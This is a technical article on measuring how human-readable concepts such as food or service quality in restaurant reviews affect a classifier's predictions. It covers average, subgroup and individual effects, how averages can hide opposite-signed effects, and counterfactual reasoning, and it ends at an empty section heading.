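# Average, subgroup and individual effects of concepts on model predictions

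## What it means for a concept to affect a prediction

A concept effect is the change in a machine-learning model's output when a human-readable property of the input changes and everything the property does not influence stays the same. Researchers estimate concept effects to explain models whose internal computations are too complicated to follow directly, especially large neural networks. Many explanation methods score each word of a text or each pixel of a photograph, while concept-based methods use the larger units in which people describe the input, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, the work experience in a CV, or the presence of a car in a street scene. A concept effect can refer to a single input, a group of inputs that share some feature, or every input the model might receive, and an estimate that is correct for one of these can be badly wrong for another.

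The running example is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", from *CEBaB* by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews. *CEBaB* labels each of four concepts (food, ambiance, service and noise) as positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means that the review does not mention the concept. In this review, food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown. The model being explained is a sentiment classifier that takes the text and returns a probability for each rating from one to five stars.

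Concept effects in this sense are always effects on the model's output, which can differ from effects on the diner's opinion. Bad food may well lower a diner's opinion while hardly changing the output of a poorly trained classifier. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, insist on this distinction because an explanation has to describe the model as it is, even when it performs badly.

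### Two outputs for one meal

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome with the drug and another without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. This effect can differ between patients. In the restaurant case, the unit is one evening out and the review it led to, the treatment is a change in food quality, and the outcome is the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier returned the following invented probabilities for the lobster review and for the review the same diner would have written after a terrible lobster.

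| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Terrible lobster | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Difference | +0.28 | +0.37 | −0.02 | −0.45 | −0.18 |

The effect is the whole bottom row. Its entries add up to zero, since whatever probability one rating gains the others must lose. People often summarize the effect as a single number, which they can compute in several ways. The mean rating under these probabilities falls from 3.78 to 2.04 stars, a drop of 1.74. When Abraham and colleagues tabulate average effects, they take the most probable rating as the output, which gives a drop of two stars here. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark of synthetic texts, measure how sensitive a model is to a concept by adding up the absolute values of the entries. That gives 1.30 here,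 which shows the size of the effect but not its direction. Each of these summaries loses some information. For example, if a change moved equal amounts of probability from three stars to two and to four, the mean rating would stay the same.

### Setting a value and observing a value

Comparing a classifier's average output on reviews that praise the service with its average on reviews that complain about it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of service, even with unlimited data. Suppose the classifier's output depends only on the food, with a mean rating of 4.5 stars where the food is good and 2.0 where it is bad. Restaurants with good food tend to have good service, so suppose also that 80% of the reviews that praise the service praise the food, against 20% of those that complain about the service, and that the rest criticise the food. The average outputs are then 4.0 and 2.5, which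 gives an estimated service effect of 1.5 stars, although the classifier makes no use of service.

This is confounding, where the concept under study occurs together with something else that does change the output. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019). Suppose that in a set of street photographs the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier has still learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures would barely change the output for "bicycle". Many interpretability methods would nevertheless list "car" among the reasons for the classification.

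Editing out the cars is an intervention, written do(·) in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The expression E[f(X) | C = c] is the model's average output over inputs where the concept has the value c, so it also reflects whatever tends to accompany that value. E[f(X) | do(C = c)] is the average output if someone set the concept to c in every case. Setting the concept removes the influence of its usual causes, so the waiter's manners no longer give any information about the kitchen.

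Goyal and colleagues showed the difference between association and effect in an experiment simple enough for the true effect to be clear. They trained a network to report whether the single bar in an image was horizontal or vertical. In a biased version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. They then recoloured the bar in every test image, keeping its position and width the same, and measured how the output changed. The average change was zero, because with enough training data the network had learned to ignore colour. But TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples, and counts how often a small step in that direction raises the score of a class, so it picks up association.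 Kim acknowledges this problem with Yeh and Ravikumar in their 2022 review chapter, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their example is a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The concept "cat" may then look relevant to a model that depends only on colour.

### A model of where the review came from

To say what the lobster review would have looked like after a terrible lobster, one needs some account of how reviews come about. A structural causal model is such an account, written as equations. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and of a background term that stands for everything left out. In the version that Goyal and colleagues use, adapted here to reviews, there are two lines, and the classifier adds a third:

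$$(C_{\text{food}}, C_{\text{ambiance}}, C_{\text{service}}, C_{\text{noise}}) = h(\varepsilon_C), \qquad X = g(C_{\text{food}}, \dots, C_{\text{noise}}, \varepsilon_X), \qquad \text{output} = f(X)$$

The function *h* produces the state of the evening, *g* turns it into a text *X*, and *f* is the classifier. The background terms ε include the diner's mood and vocabulary. Intervening on food means overwriting its value, keeping the background terms fixed and rerunning the remaining equations. Anyone who can run the classifier knows *f* exactly, whereas *g* is the natural process by which people write reviews, and nobody has a formula for it. The classifier receives only the text, so a concept can influence the output only through *X*.

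Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, but they note that this assumption may fail, for instance when concepts exclude each other. Toker and colleagues let concepts cause one another. If noise makes waiters mishear orders, for example, then setting noise to negative should also worsen the service, and the counterfactual review, the text as it would have been, should mention both. One of their datasets consists of simulated job applications in which gender influences a candidate's quality only through factors such as education and work experience. A counterfactual application that changed the gender but kept these factors fixed would omit this influence. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) hold such intermediate concepts fixed when they want the direct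 effect and let them vary when they want the total effect. Two analysts can agree on every output of a classifier but report different effects for the same concept because they disagree about what the concept causes.

### The three levels

The individual effect is the easiest to picture. Abraham and colleagues call it the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. Write *u* for the circumstances behind a review, here the evening and the diner, and *x<sub>u</sub>* for the review that came of them. For a change of the concept *C* from *c* to *c′*,

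$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x_u,\, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\, U = u\right] - f(x_u)$$

The first term is the classifier's expected output on the review that the same evening would have produced with the concept changed. The second is its output on the real review. The first term is an expectation because one evening could lead to more than one wording. The synthetic texts of Toker and colleagues don't need this expectation, because a language model writes them with all randomness switched off, so fixed circumstances lead to exactly one counterfactual text. For a real diner, the counterfactual text does not exist, which causes most of the practical difficulty with individual effects.

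The average effect, which Goyal and colleagues named the causal concept effect or CaCE, does not refer to any particular review:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = m(c') - m(c), \qquad \text{where } m(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = a)\right]$$

Here *m*(*a*) is the classifier's average output when someone gives the concept the value *a* in every case.

Reversing the direction of a change in a concept reverses the sign of its average effect. A concept with three possible values has six directed changes, so the four concepts of a restaurant review have twenty-four, each with its own average. Goyal and colleagues also suggest a version for concepts with many values, which starts from the value that a given image actually has. This is still not an individual effect, because every image with the same starting value receives the same number.

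Between these two lies the conditional effect, the average over inputs that share some feature *V*, such as reviews of seafood restaurants or reviews that complain about the service:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c' \mid V = v) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\, V = v\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c),\, V = v\right]$$

These effects have close counterparts in the statistics of medical trials. CaCE is the average treatment effect with a concept in place of the drug, and ICaCE is the individual treatment effect. The conditional effect corresponds to the group or conditional average treatment effect, depending on how finely *V* divides the inputs. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) gives a single formula for the averages, the expected difference between the two potential outcomes given whatever information *V* the analyst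 chooses. The formula gives the overall average when *V* contains no information, group averages when *V* is group membership, and the finest average that the measurements allow when *V* includes every measured feature. It does not give the individual effect. Two reviews may have identical labels for food, ambiance, service and noise, and the classifier may still respond quite differently to a change of food in each, because one has a single word about the lobster and the other has a paragraph.

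### How the levels add up

For a feature that the concept does not influence, the average effect is the mean of the conditional effects, each weighted by the share of inputs in its group. If Δ(*u*) stands for the output with the concept set to *c′* minus the output with it set to *c*, for the same circumstances *u*, the average effect is also the plain mean of the individual differences:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \sum_v P(V = v)\;\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c' \mid V = v) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\Delta(u)\right]$$

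Both equalities hold separately for each entry of the output vector. For example, suppose a collection has 1,000 reviews, 250 of seafood restaurants and 750 of cafés. Changing food from positive to negative lowers the mean predicted rating by 2.4 stars in every seafood review and by 0.8 stars in every café review. The average effect is 0.25 × (−2.4) + 0.75 × (−0.8) = −1.2 stars, although no single review has an effect of that size.

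The mean has to run over all the inputs, whatever value of the concept they started with. An easy mistake is to collect only the reviews that praise the food, imagine bad food in each of them, and average the changes. This gives the effect for reviews that already praise the food, which can differ from the effect for all reviews. Suppose 180 of the seafood reviews praise the food, but only 120 of the café reviews do, since most people who write about a café do not mention the food. Of these 300 reviews, 60% concern seafood, and the average change is 0.6 × (−2.4) + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −1.76 stars. The corresponding quantity in trials is called the average treatment effect on the treated, or on the untreated if *c* is the control condition. It equals the effect for all reviews when the reviews that praise the food respond, on average, like the rest.

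Calculating the effect for all inputs also requires comparing the two versions of every review that originally had a different value of the concept. In their experiment with coloured bars, Goyal and colleagues recoloured every test image red or green and signed the differences so that they all measured a change in the same direction. The estimator of Gat and colleagues has separate terms for texts with the old value, the new value and neither; for texts with neither, both sides of the comparison are approximations. Toker and colleagues also average over all test inputs, comparing each text's two counterfactual versions. Abraham and colleagues average over the pairs of reviews in their dataset that come from the same original and differ only in the concept at issue, so the result describes only the reviews that have such a pair.

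The intervention would also break up the group of reviews that already praise the food, since none of them would belong to it after the change. The same goes for reviews to which the classifier gave four stars. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a question about such a group is counterfactual in the strict sense, because the analyst has to define the group by what actually happened and then work out what would have happened to the same reviews under the intervention. In general, this takes a full structural causal model. The effect for a group that the intervention leaves intact, such as reviews of seafood restaurants, can look similar on paper, but estimating it only requires knowing how the output is distributed when somebody sets the concept.

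### Which level an explanation should address

Goyal and colleagues wanted to explain how a classifier treats an entire class of inputs. They write that local explanations, which cover a single prediction, are important for examining individual cases, but that global ones tell us more about a model's overall robustness and are more useful for deciding whether to deploy it. They also had a technical reason: methods that summarise many inputs are much more exposed to confounding than most methods that explain one image by its pixels, because the pixels of a given image determine the output. That is a fair reason to begin with the global problem, but it does not apply to explanations of single inputs by concept. To change the food quality in one review, or the sex of the doctor in one photograph, somebody has to decide what else would have changed with it, and that decision involves the same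 uncertainty about how inputs are generated.

Abraham and colleagues consider the most practical question to be why a model gave the output it did for an actual input. They list three questions about the food in a review: how changing it would affect the output for this particular dining experience, how it would affect the output on average across dining experiences, and how large the average effect is regardless of direction. They base their main measure of explanation quality on the first question and do not test explanation methods on the other two. They do report the average effects of concepts on their classifiers' outputs, to check whether the models have learned how each aspect of a meal really influences a rating.

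Which effect is useful depends on who is asking. A restaurant owner who wants to know why the classifier gave a customer's review two stars learns little from an average of −1.2, which in the example above is wrong for every review. The effect for a single review is of little use to a company choosing between two classifiers. Gat and colleagues have a user like the company in mind. Their example is a hiring model, and the aim is to find out whether gender generally affects its decisions more than experience does. They therefore state their criterion for a faithful explanation in terms of average effects.

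Individual effects have an advantage as a standard for judging explanation methods, because every average can be computed from them. A method that predicts every individual effect correctly will therefore also get the averages right, whereas a method that gets the averages right can still be wrong about individual inputs. However, averages are easier to estimate, because errors on single inputs can offset one another in a mean. Bi and colleagues add that the overall average is one number, which statisticians can estimate fairly efficiently, while the conditional effect is an unknown function that becomes harder to learn as the number of features grows. An accurate average may therefore be more useful than many unreliable individual estimates.

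The average has a weakness of its own in the use that Goyal and colleagues recommend. Their definition refers explicitly to the process that generates the inputs, and the weighted sum above shows why it must. If the classifier is moved to a website where 750 of every 1,000 reviews concern seafood restaurants and 250 concern cafés, the average effect of bad food goes from −1.2 to −2.0 stars, although the classifier's response to each review has not changed. A company that uses an average effect to make deployment decisions therefore needs the average for the inputs the model will receive in deployment, and the mix in its test data may be quite different.

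## How a near-zero average can hide large effects

In an invented example, someone adds the words "lively and loud" to each of 100 reviews and runs the sentiment classifier on both versions. Fifty of the reviews are about bars, and the words raise their predicted ratings by 0.30 stars each. The other fifty are about fine-dining restaurants, and the words lower their predicted ratings by 0.28 stars each. The average effect is (50 × 0.30 − 50 × 0.28) / 100 = 0.01 stars. The mean absolute effect, the average size of the change regardless of direction, is (50 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.28) / 100 = 0.29 stars.

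Every one of the 100 predictions moved by more than a quarter of a star, but an analyst who saw only the average would probably conclude that noise doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. The average still correctly measures how the overall mean rating would shift if every reviewer added these words.

### Variation between and within subgroups

The variance of the individual effects shows how much they differ. Write Δ(*u*) for the individual effect, as before, and *V* for the feature that defines the subgroups. The variance then splits into two parts:

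$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\Delta(u)\right] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_v\left(\mathbb{E}[\Delta(u) \mid V = v]\right)}_{\text{between subgroups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_v\left(\mathrm{Var}[\Delta(u) \mid V = v]\right)}_{\text{within subgroups}}$$

In the example, every effect lies 0.29 above or below the mean of 0.01, so the total variance is 0.29² = 0.0841. How much of that variance lies between subgroups depends on the feature the analyst uses to define them. Suppose the weekend reviews cover 30 bars and 20 fine-dining restaurants, the weekday reviews cover the other 20 bars and 30 fine-dining restaurants, and each of two cities has 25 of each type.

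| Feature that defines the subgroups | Average effect in each subgroup | Variance between | Variance within | Share between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of venue | +0.30 and −0.28 | 0.0841 | 0 | 100% |
| Weekend or weekday | +0.07 and −0.05 | 0.0034 | 0.0807 | 4% |
| City | +0.01 and +0.01 | 0 | 0.0841 | 0% |

An analyst who checked the cities would find an average effect close to zero in both and might conclude that the words do nothing. Positive and negative effects can cancel within subgroups just as they do overall, so subgroup averages show the difference only if the subgroups are split by a feature related to the sign of the effect.

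Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, make this split for randomised experiments by regressing the individual effects on characteristics measured before treatment. The variation that the regression predicts is systematic, the rest is idiosyncratic, and the systematic share works like the R² of an ordinary regression. When the only characteristic is group membership, the predictions are the group averages, which gives the table above. They can only put bounds on the systematic share, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. With a classifier and two versions of each review, an analyst can calculate the share directly, provided the second version accurately represents what the reviewer would have written.

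"Idiosyncratic" means only that the measured characteristics do not explain the variation. In the city row, all of the variation would count as idiosyncratic, even though the type of venue explains it completely. A linear regression can also miss an effect that depends on a combination of two features, unless the analyst includes their product. Trying many features until one separates the effects can instead find differences that aren't real. Bi and colleagues warn that small groups are easy to discover by chance, and that using the same data to find and evaluate a group overstates the evidence.

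### No effect on average and no effect on any input

Statisticians distinguish two claims that a treatment does nothing. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, sets them side by side under the names of Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher. For *N* units with individual effects Δ<sub>1</sub>, …, Δ<sub>N</sub>,

$$H_0(\text{Neyman}): \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i = 0, \qquad\qquad H_0(\text{Fisher}): \ \Delta_i = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

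Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but not the other way round. If the fine-dining effect were −0.30 instead of −0.28, Neyman's hypothesis would be exactly true of the 100 reviews, but Fisher's would be false for all of them. According to *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015), Fisher never explicitly used potential outcomes, and later authors inferred that he had in mind the hypothesis now attributed to him. Neyman apparently saw less practical use in detecting effects on single units when the average was zero. His view is reasonable when everybody has to be treated alike, but much less so when the goal is to explain one prediction.

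Fisher's hypothesis that the treatment does nothing to anyone is called sharp because it determines every missing outcome. If it is true, each unit would have had the same outcome in the other group. To test it, the analyst reshuffles the treatment labels thousands of times, computes the difference between the group averages each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the difference in the real experiment. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) cautions against treating the result as a test of the average effect, because some of these tests reject a true hypothesis of zero average effect too often, even in very large experiments.

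Fisher's randomisation test can also miss effects. Ding simulated an experiment on 100 units, 70 of them treated, in which the individual effects varied and the treated outcomes were more spread out than the untreated ones. Over 1,000 random assignments, Neyman's test rejected its hypothesis of a zero average effect 70 times, while Fisher's test rejected its hypothesis of no effect on any unit only 8 times. Fisher's hypothesis was false, and a 5% test should reject about 50 times even when its hypothesis is true. The result is odd because a non-zero average effect means that at least one unit has an effect. It arises because the two tests estimate the variance of the difference in averages differently, and here Fisher's estimate was much too large. Both tests use a difference in averages, in which opposite effects cancel, so a non-significant result is weak evidence about whether individual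 units respond. Ding notes that the randomisation test also works with other statistics.

Effects that an average hides are easier to detect when a researcher can run the classifier on two versions of the same text. The classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so if adding words changes its output on even one review, those words sometimes matter. This test doesn't show whether the concept or the wording caused the change.

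### Interactions and crossing lines

Effects of opposite sign arise when the concept interacts with something else in the input. Let *L* be 1 if the review contains "lively and loud" and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be 1 for fine dining and 0 for bars. The invented classifier then fits the equation

$$\text{rating} = a + 0.30\,L + b\,F - 0.58\,L F$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that do not affect the result. Adding the words changes the rating by 0.30 − 0.58*F*. Without the product *LF*, the change would be 0.30 in every review, and the average would describe each of them exactly. With the product, the average effect is 0.30 − 0.58*p*, where *p* is the share of fine-dining reviews. It is 0.01 when *p* is one half and 0.18 when *p* is 20%. At 80% it is −0.16. The near-zero average is therefore an accident of the mix of venues.

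The moderator, the feature that the effect's sign depends on, can also be another concept. A mention of noise might raise the prediction for a review that praises a party atmosphere and lower it for one that praises a candlelit room. Sign reversals also occur in language models.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on which output the analyst looks at. Many classifiers compute a score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities. Suppose the classes are "bad", "middling" and "good", and a concept always lowers the score for "bad" by one and raises the score for "good" by one. There is no interaction in the scores. But if a review starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "middling" rises from 0.30 to 0.38, because "bad" loses more probability than "good" gains. If a review starts with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, "bad" loses less than "good" gains, and the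 probability of "middling" falls from 0.30 to 0.15. An average over both reviews can make the effect on "middling" look small, even though the concept lowers the probability of "bad" and raises the probability of "good" in every review.

Researchers who work with tabular data met the same problem with single features. Their standard plot is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw it, they set one feature to a given value in every row of the data, leave the other features unchanged, average the model's predictions, and repeat this across the feature's range. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing one curve for each row instead, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves. If the feature does not interact with the others, the ICE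 curves are parallel.

Their first example has three features, each drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, and an outcome generated by

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

The bracketed term is 1 when *X*<sub>3</sub> is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the slope of *Y* in *X*<sub>2</sub> is +5 for about half of the rows and −5 for the other half. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model made of many small decision trees to 1,000 such rows. The partial dependence plot for *X*<sub>2</sub> was almost flat, which suggested that the feature hardly mattered, but the ICE curves formed two crossing bundles, one rising and one falling. The plot for *X*<sub>3</sub> was also flat. Moving *X*<sub>3</sub> from below zero to above it changes *Y* by 10*X*<sub>2</sub>, which averages to zero but has a mean absolute value of 5. Only *X*<sub>1</sub> has a non-zero average effect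 in the equation that generated the data, so ranking the features by average effect would put it first, even though it is the least important and can change *Y* by at most 0.4.

They also found crossing curves in real data. One dataset covered 156 patients from a clinical trial for depression who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The feature was the treatment, so each patient's curve was a line between the predictions for the two treatments. The average line was flat, but individual lines ranged from a 3-point drop to a 3-point rise on the Hamilton scale of depressive symptoms, a span of almost 20% of the range of scores observed in the trial. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

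These are the model's predictions, and a flexible model can fit interactions that do not exist in the patients. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues mixed the real plot with 19 plots made from simulated data without any interaction. They judged the real plot clearly recognisable, which corresponds to a significance level of 1 in 20. In a second check, on how the acidity of white wines affects their quality ratings, they thought the real plot would be easy to confuse with a simulated one and called the evidence modest. Whether an interaction also exists in the data matters less for explaining a model, because an interaction that exists only in the model still affects its predictions.

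ICE curves become unreadable when there are many rows, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Curves of different shapes also show that a feature interacts with others, but not which ones. In *REPID*, Herbinger and colleagues (2022) therefore use the other features to split the curves into groups with similar shapes, and draw one average for each group. For both the curves and their averages, the analyst sets a feature to values that may never occur with the rest of the row, such as brand-new wiring in a very old house, and the model has to extrapolate. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that this can mislead when features are both correlated and interacting, and extends the grouping to other kinds of curve.

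More recent work measures the spread of the curves with a single number. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) takes the variance of the individual effects around their mean at each value of a feature, averages these variances over the values and takes the square root. The result measures how strongly the feature interacts with all the others. In the example of the bars it would be 0.29. *Effector* (2024), a Python package, reports a similar heterogeneity score next to each average curve and uses these scores to decide which features to split into subregions. Concepts in text have only a few values, so there is no curve to draw, but the same number can be reported next to a concept's average effect.

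### Averages that are zero by construction

In the examples so far, the average was near zero because the effects happened to balance, but some averages are zero whatever the model does. The simplest case mixes a change with its reverse. Abraham and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a widely used language model, to predict ratings, and changing the food from negative to positive raised its output by 1.90 stars on average. The reverse change averages −1.90, so the mean of the two is zero. They explain in a footnote that this cancellation is why they take absolute values when they combine a concept's changes into one number. Something similar can happen less visibly in a dataset of edits. If an analyst makes the food bad in each review that praises it and good in each review that complains about it, then averages all the changes as "the effect of food", the increases and decreases largely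 cancel.

Averaging the changes in the five output probabilities can also hide large effects. These changes add up to zero, so their average is zero for every review and every concept, even if the edit moves the whole prediction from one star to five.

The third case arises when the two things under comparison have no natural order. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, study systems that choose at random what to show people. In their main example a language model writes two pitches for a loan, each tailored to the person who will read it, and the system shows one of them. The effect for that person is the outcome with the pitch they saw minus the outcome with the pitch they did not see. Call the outcomes that the two pitches would produce *Y*(0) and *Y*(1). Half the time the effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and half the time it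 is *Y*(0) − *Y*(1), so the expected effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y(1) - Y(0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y(0) - Y(1)\right] = 0$$

for each person, however different the pitches are. Athey and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin for each unit and calling the result a treatment.

To get a meaningful average, the analyst has to give the comparison a direction. Athey and colleagues do this with a function of the two pitches that changes sign when they trade places, such as the concreteness of the first minus the concreteness of the second. Among people whose two pitches differ in concreteness, they take the average outcome for those who saw the more concrete pitch and subtract the average for those who saw the less concrete one. They stress that this difference is not the effect of concreteness alone, because concrete pitches may also tell more of a story or appeal more to guilt. Similarly,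 if an analyst asks a language model for two rewordings of each review and compares them in arbitrary order, the average difference will be about zero until the analyst decides which rewording counts as the changed one.

### Where to take the absolute value

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation only if it happens early enough in the calculation. The absolute causal concept effect of Abraham and colleagues combines all the changes of a concept into one measure of size:

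$$\mathrm{ACaCE}_f(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\{c,\,c'\}} \left|\,\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c \to c')\,\right|$$

The sum runs over the *K* pairs of values the concept can take, and a restaurant concept has three such pairs. For the food concept and the BERT classifier, the three average effects are 1.90, 1.00 and −0.82 stars, so the measure, the mean of their absolute values, is 1.24. For noise, the effects are 0.75, 0.44 and −0.23, so the measure is 0.47. Taking absolute values keeps a change and its reverse from cancelling, but effects on different reviews can still cancel because they are averaged first. For "lively and loud", the measure is |0.01| = 0.01.

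If the analyst takes the absolute value of each review's effect first and averages afterwards, the result is 0.29. In general

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta(u)]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u\left[\,|\Delta(u)|\,\right]$$

and the two sides are equal only when no two inputs have effects of opposite sign. The gap between them, 0.28 here, measures the cancellation. Taking the absolute value after averaging within subgroups gives something in between, which depends on the subgroups: 0.29 for types of venue and 0.01 for cities. Toker and colleagues compute their sensitivity scores input by input, so opposite effects do not cancel in them.

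Mixing the two orders leads to errors. Abraham and colleagues also define an error measure for explanation methods that compares a method's predictions with the absolute causal concept effect. It takes the absolute value after averaging over reviews for the classifier, but before averaging for the explanation method. If a method predicted every effect in the "lively and loud" example perfectly, its predictions would have a mean size of 0.29 and the reference value would be 0.01, so the measure would give it an error of 0.28. Abraham and colleagues do not use this measure in their own evaluation.

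### Separating the concept from the rewording

Incidental edits can inflate the mean absolute effect. A person who edits a review to change the noise level usually changes other things too, such as sentence length or the choice of an adjective, and the classifier may react to these. Such reactions tend to cancel in a plain average if they are not systematically in one direction, but an average of absolute values counts each of them as an effect.

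Suppose that a concept has no effect on any review, but rewording shifts the output by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 stars. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the measured mean absolute effect will be about 0.08 stars, however many reviews are collected. Subtracting 0.08 from every result would overcorrect larger effects. Where the true effect is 0.30, the same noise raises the mean absolute effect by less than 0.001, because it almost never changes the sign. The distortion is greatest for concepts with little effect, which are the ones where an analyst most wants to know whether there is any effect at all.

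Editing noise can be measured with edits that leave the concept unchanged, because any change in the output after such an edit comes from the rewording. One version of this check compares two independent edits of the same review made with the same goal. CEBaB contains 176 such pairs. Abraham and colleagues compared the star ratings that people gave to the two texts in each pair and found that most differed by at most one star. They concluded that editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the final score. That is a fair reading for averages but less reassuring for single reviews, because one star is more than 0.72, the average effect on the same human ratings of changing the noise concept from negative to positive. The comparison also covers only human ratings, so measuring the noise in a classifier's individual effects would require running the classifier on both texts of each pair.

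The variance is easier to correct than the mean absolute effect. The difference between two independent rewordings contains the noise of both, so half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance of one. If rewording noise is unrelated to the size of the true effect, subtracting that estimate from the variance of the measured effects leaves the variance of the true effects. In the invented example, if the measured variance were 0.0941 and the average squared difference between paired rewordings were 0.02, the corrected variance would be 0.0941 − 0.01 = 0.0841, the value without noise.

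Comparing two edited versions of a review cannot reveal a shift that all edits share. If editors tend to write shorter and blunter sentences than the diners who wrote the reviews, both versions will have this property, and it will cancel out of their difference. Comparing the original with a reworded version that keeps every concept the same does reveal the shift, because only one of the two texts has been edited. If the average difference in that comparison is not zero, it is part of the measured effect of every concept, and the analyst should subtract it before deciding whether an average of 0.01 means anything.

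## The counterfactual input that nobody observes

A patient with a headache either takes a tablet or does not, so a doctor can observe only one of the two outcomes. Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A larger trial does not solve it, because each added patient also has only one observed outcome. Bi and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that statisticians have to estimate summaries, such as averages, because nobody observes an individual effect.

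Holland also described how people get around the problem in daily life. Someone who flips a light switch on and off sees both outcomes for the same lamp. This works if the lamp responds the same way every time and one flip does not affect the next. A trained classifier meets both conditions, because it gives the same output for the same text whenever it is run, and rating one review does not change how it rates another.

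To measure a concept's effect on a prediction, we need the text that would have been written if the concept had been different. The classifier can rate that text once we have it, but nobody observes it. Suppose a diner wrote "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". If the lobster had been terrible, the same diner might have written "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", the version Abraham and colleagues give, or "Rubbery lobster and a rude waiter, though the room was lovely". Suppose the classifier gives these two texts mean ratings of 2.04 and 2.60, against 3.78 for the original. The effect of the food on this review is then either −1.74 or −1.18 stars, and running the classifier again can't determine which.

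This difficulty is specific to concepts. An analyst who asks what happens when the word "Excellent" becomes "Terrible" has no missing data, because the question specifies the second text. But in that text, "Terrible lobster and decor, but rude waiter", the decor has become terrible along with the lobster.

### Three steps for one review

Judea Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background terms of the structural causal model from what was observed. Action changes the concept's value. Prediction reruns the equations with the inferred background terms.

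Suppose, for illustration, that a bad night in the kitchen also makes the service worse. Let *F* be +1 for good food and −1 for bad food, and let the service be good whenever

$$0.5\,F + \varepsilon_S > 0$$

where ε<sub>S</sub> stands for everything else that affects the waiter and follows a standard normal distribution. Food has no influence on the decor or the noise in this example.

**Abduction.** In the lobster review, the food is good and the waiter is rude, so 0.5 + ε<sub>S</sub> was at most zero, which means ε<sub>S</sub> was at most −0.5. Something other than the kitchen made the waiter rude. The review also shows that the diner writes tersely, mentions the food first, ends with the complaint and does not comment on the noise.

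**Action.** The analyst sets *F* to −1 and ignores whatever would normally determine the food.

In the prediction step, the service score is now −0.5 + ε<sub>S</sub>, which is at most −1, so the waiter is still rude, and the decor is still excellent. A terse diner with the same habits writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the classifier returns 2.04 stars.

Without abduction, the result would be different. On a random evening with bad food, the service in this example is bad 69% of the time, but on this particular evening it is certain to be bad. For a diner who reported good food and good service, abduction shows only that ε<sub>S</sub> was above −0.5, so the service would have stayed good after a bad meal with a probability of 45%, compared with 31% on a random evening with bad food. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and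 colleagues, 2024) stresses the same distinction between intervening on a system, which lets a researcher draw new, unrelated observations from it, and asking a counterfactual question about an observation that already exists.

Nobody can carry out these steps exactly for a real review, because abduction requires the function *g* that maps an evening to a text. Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write the review that would have resulted if one aspect of the meal had been different, so the crowdworkers did all three steps in their heads. Toker and colleagues avoid the problem by generating the texts themselves. Their program records every background term as it draws it, so abduction only requires looking up the values.

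### The luck of the wording

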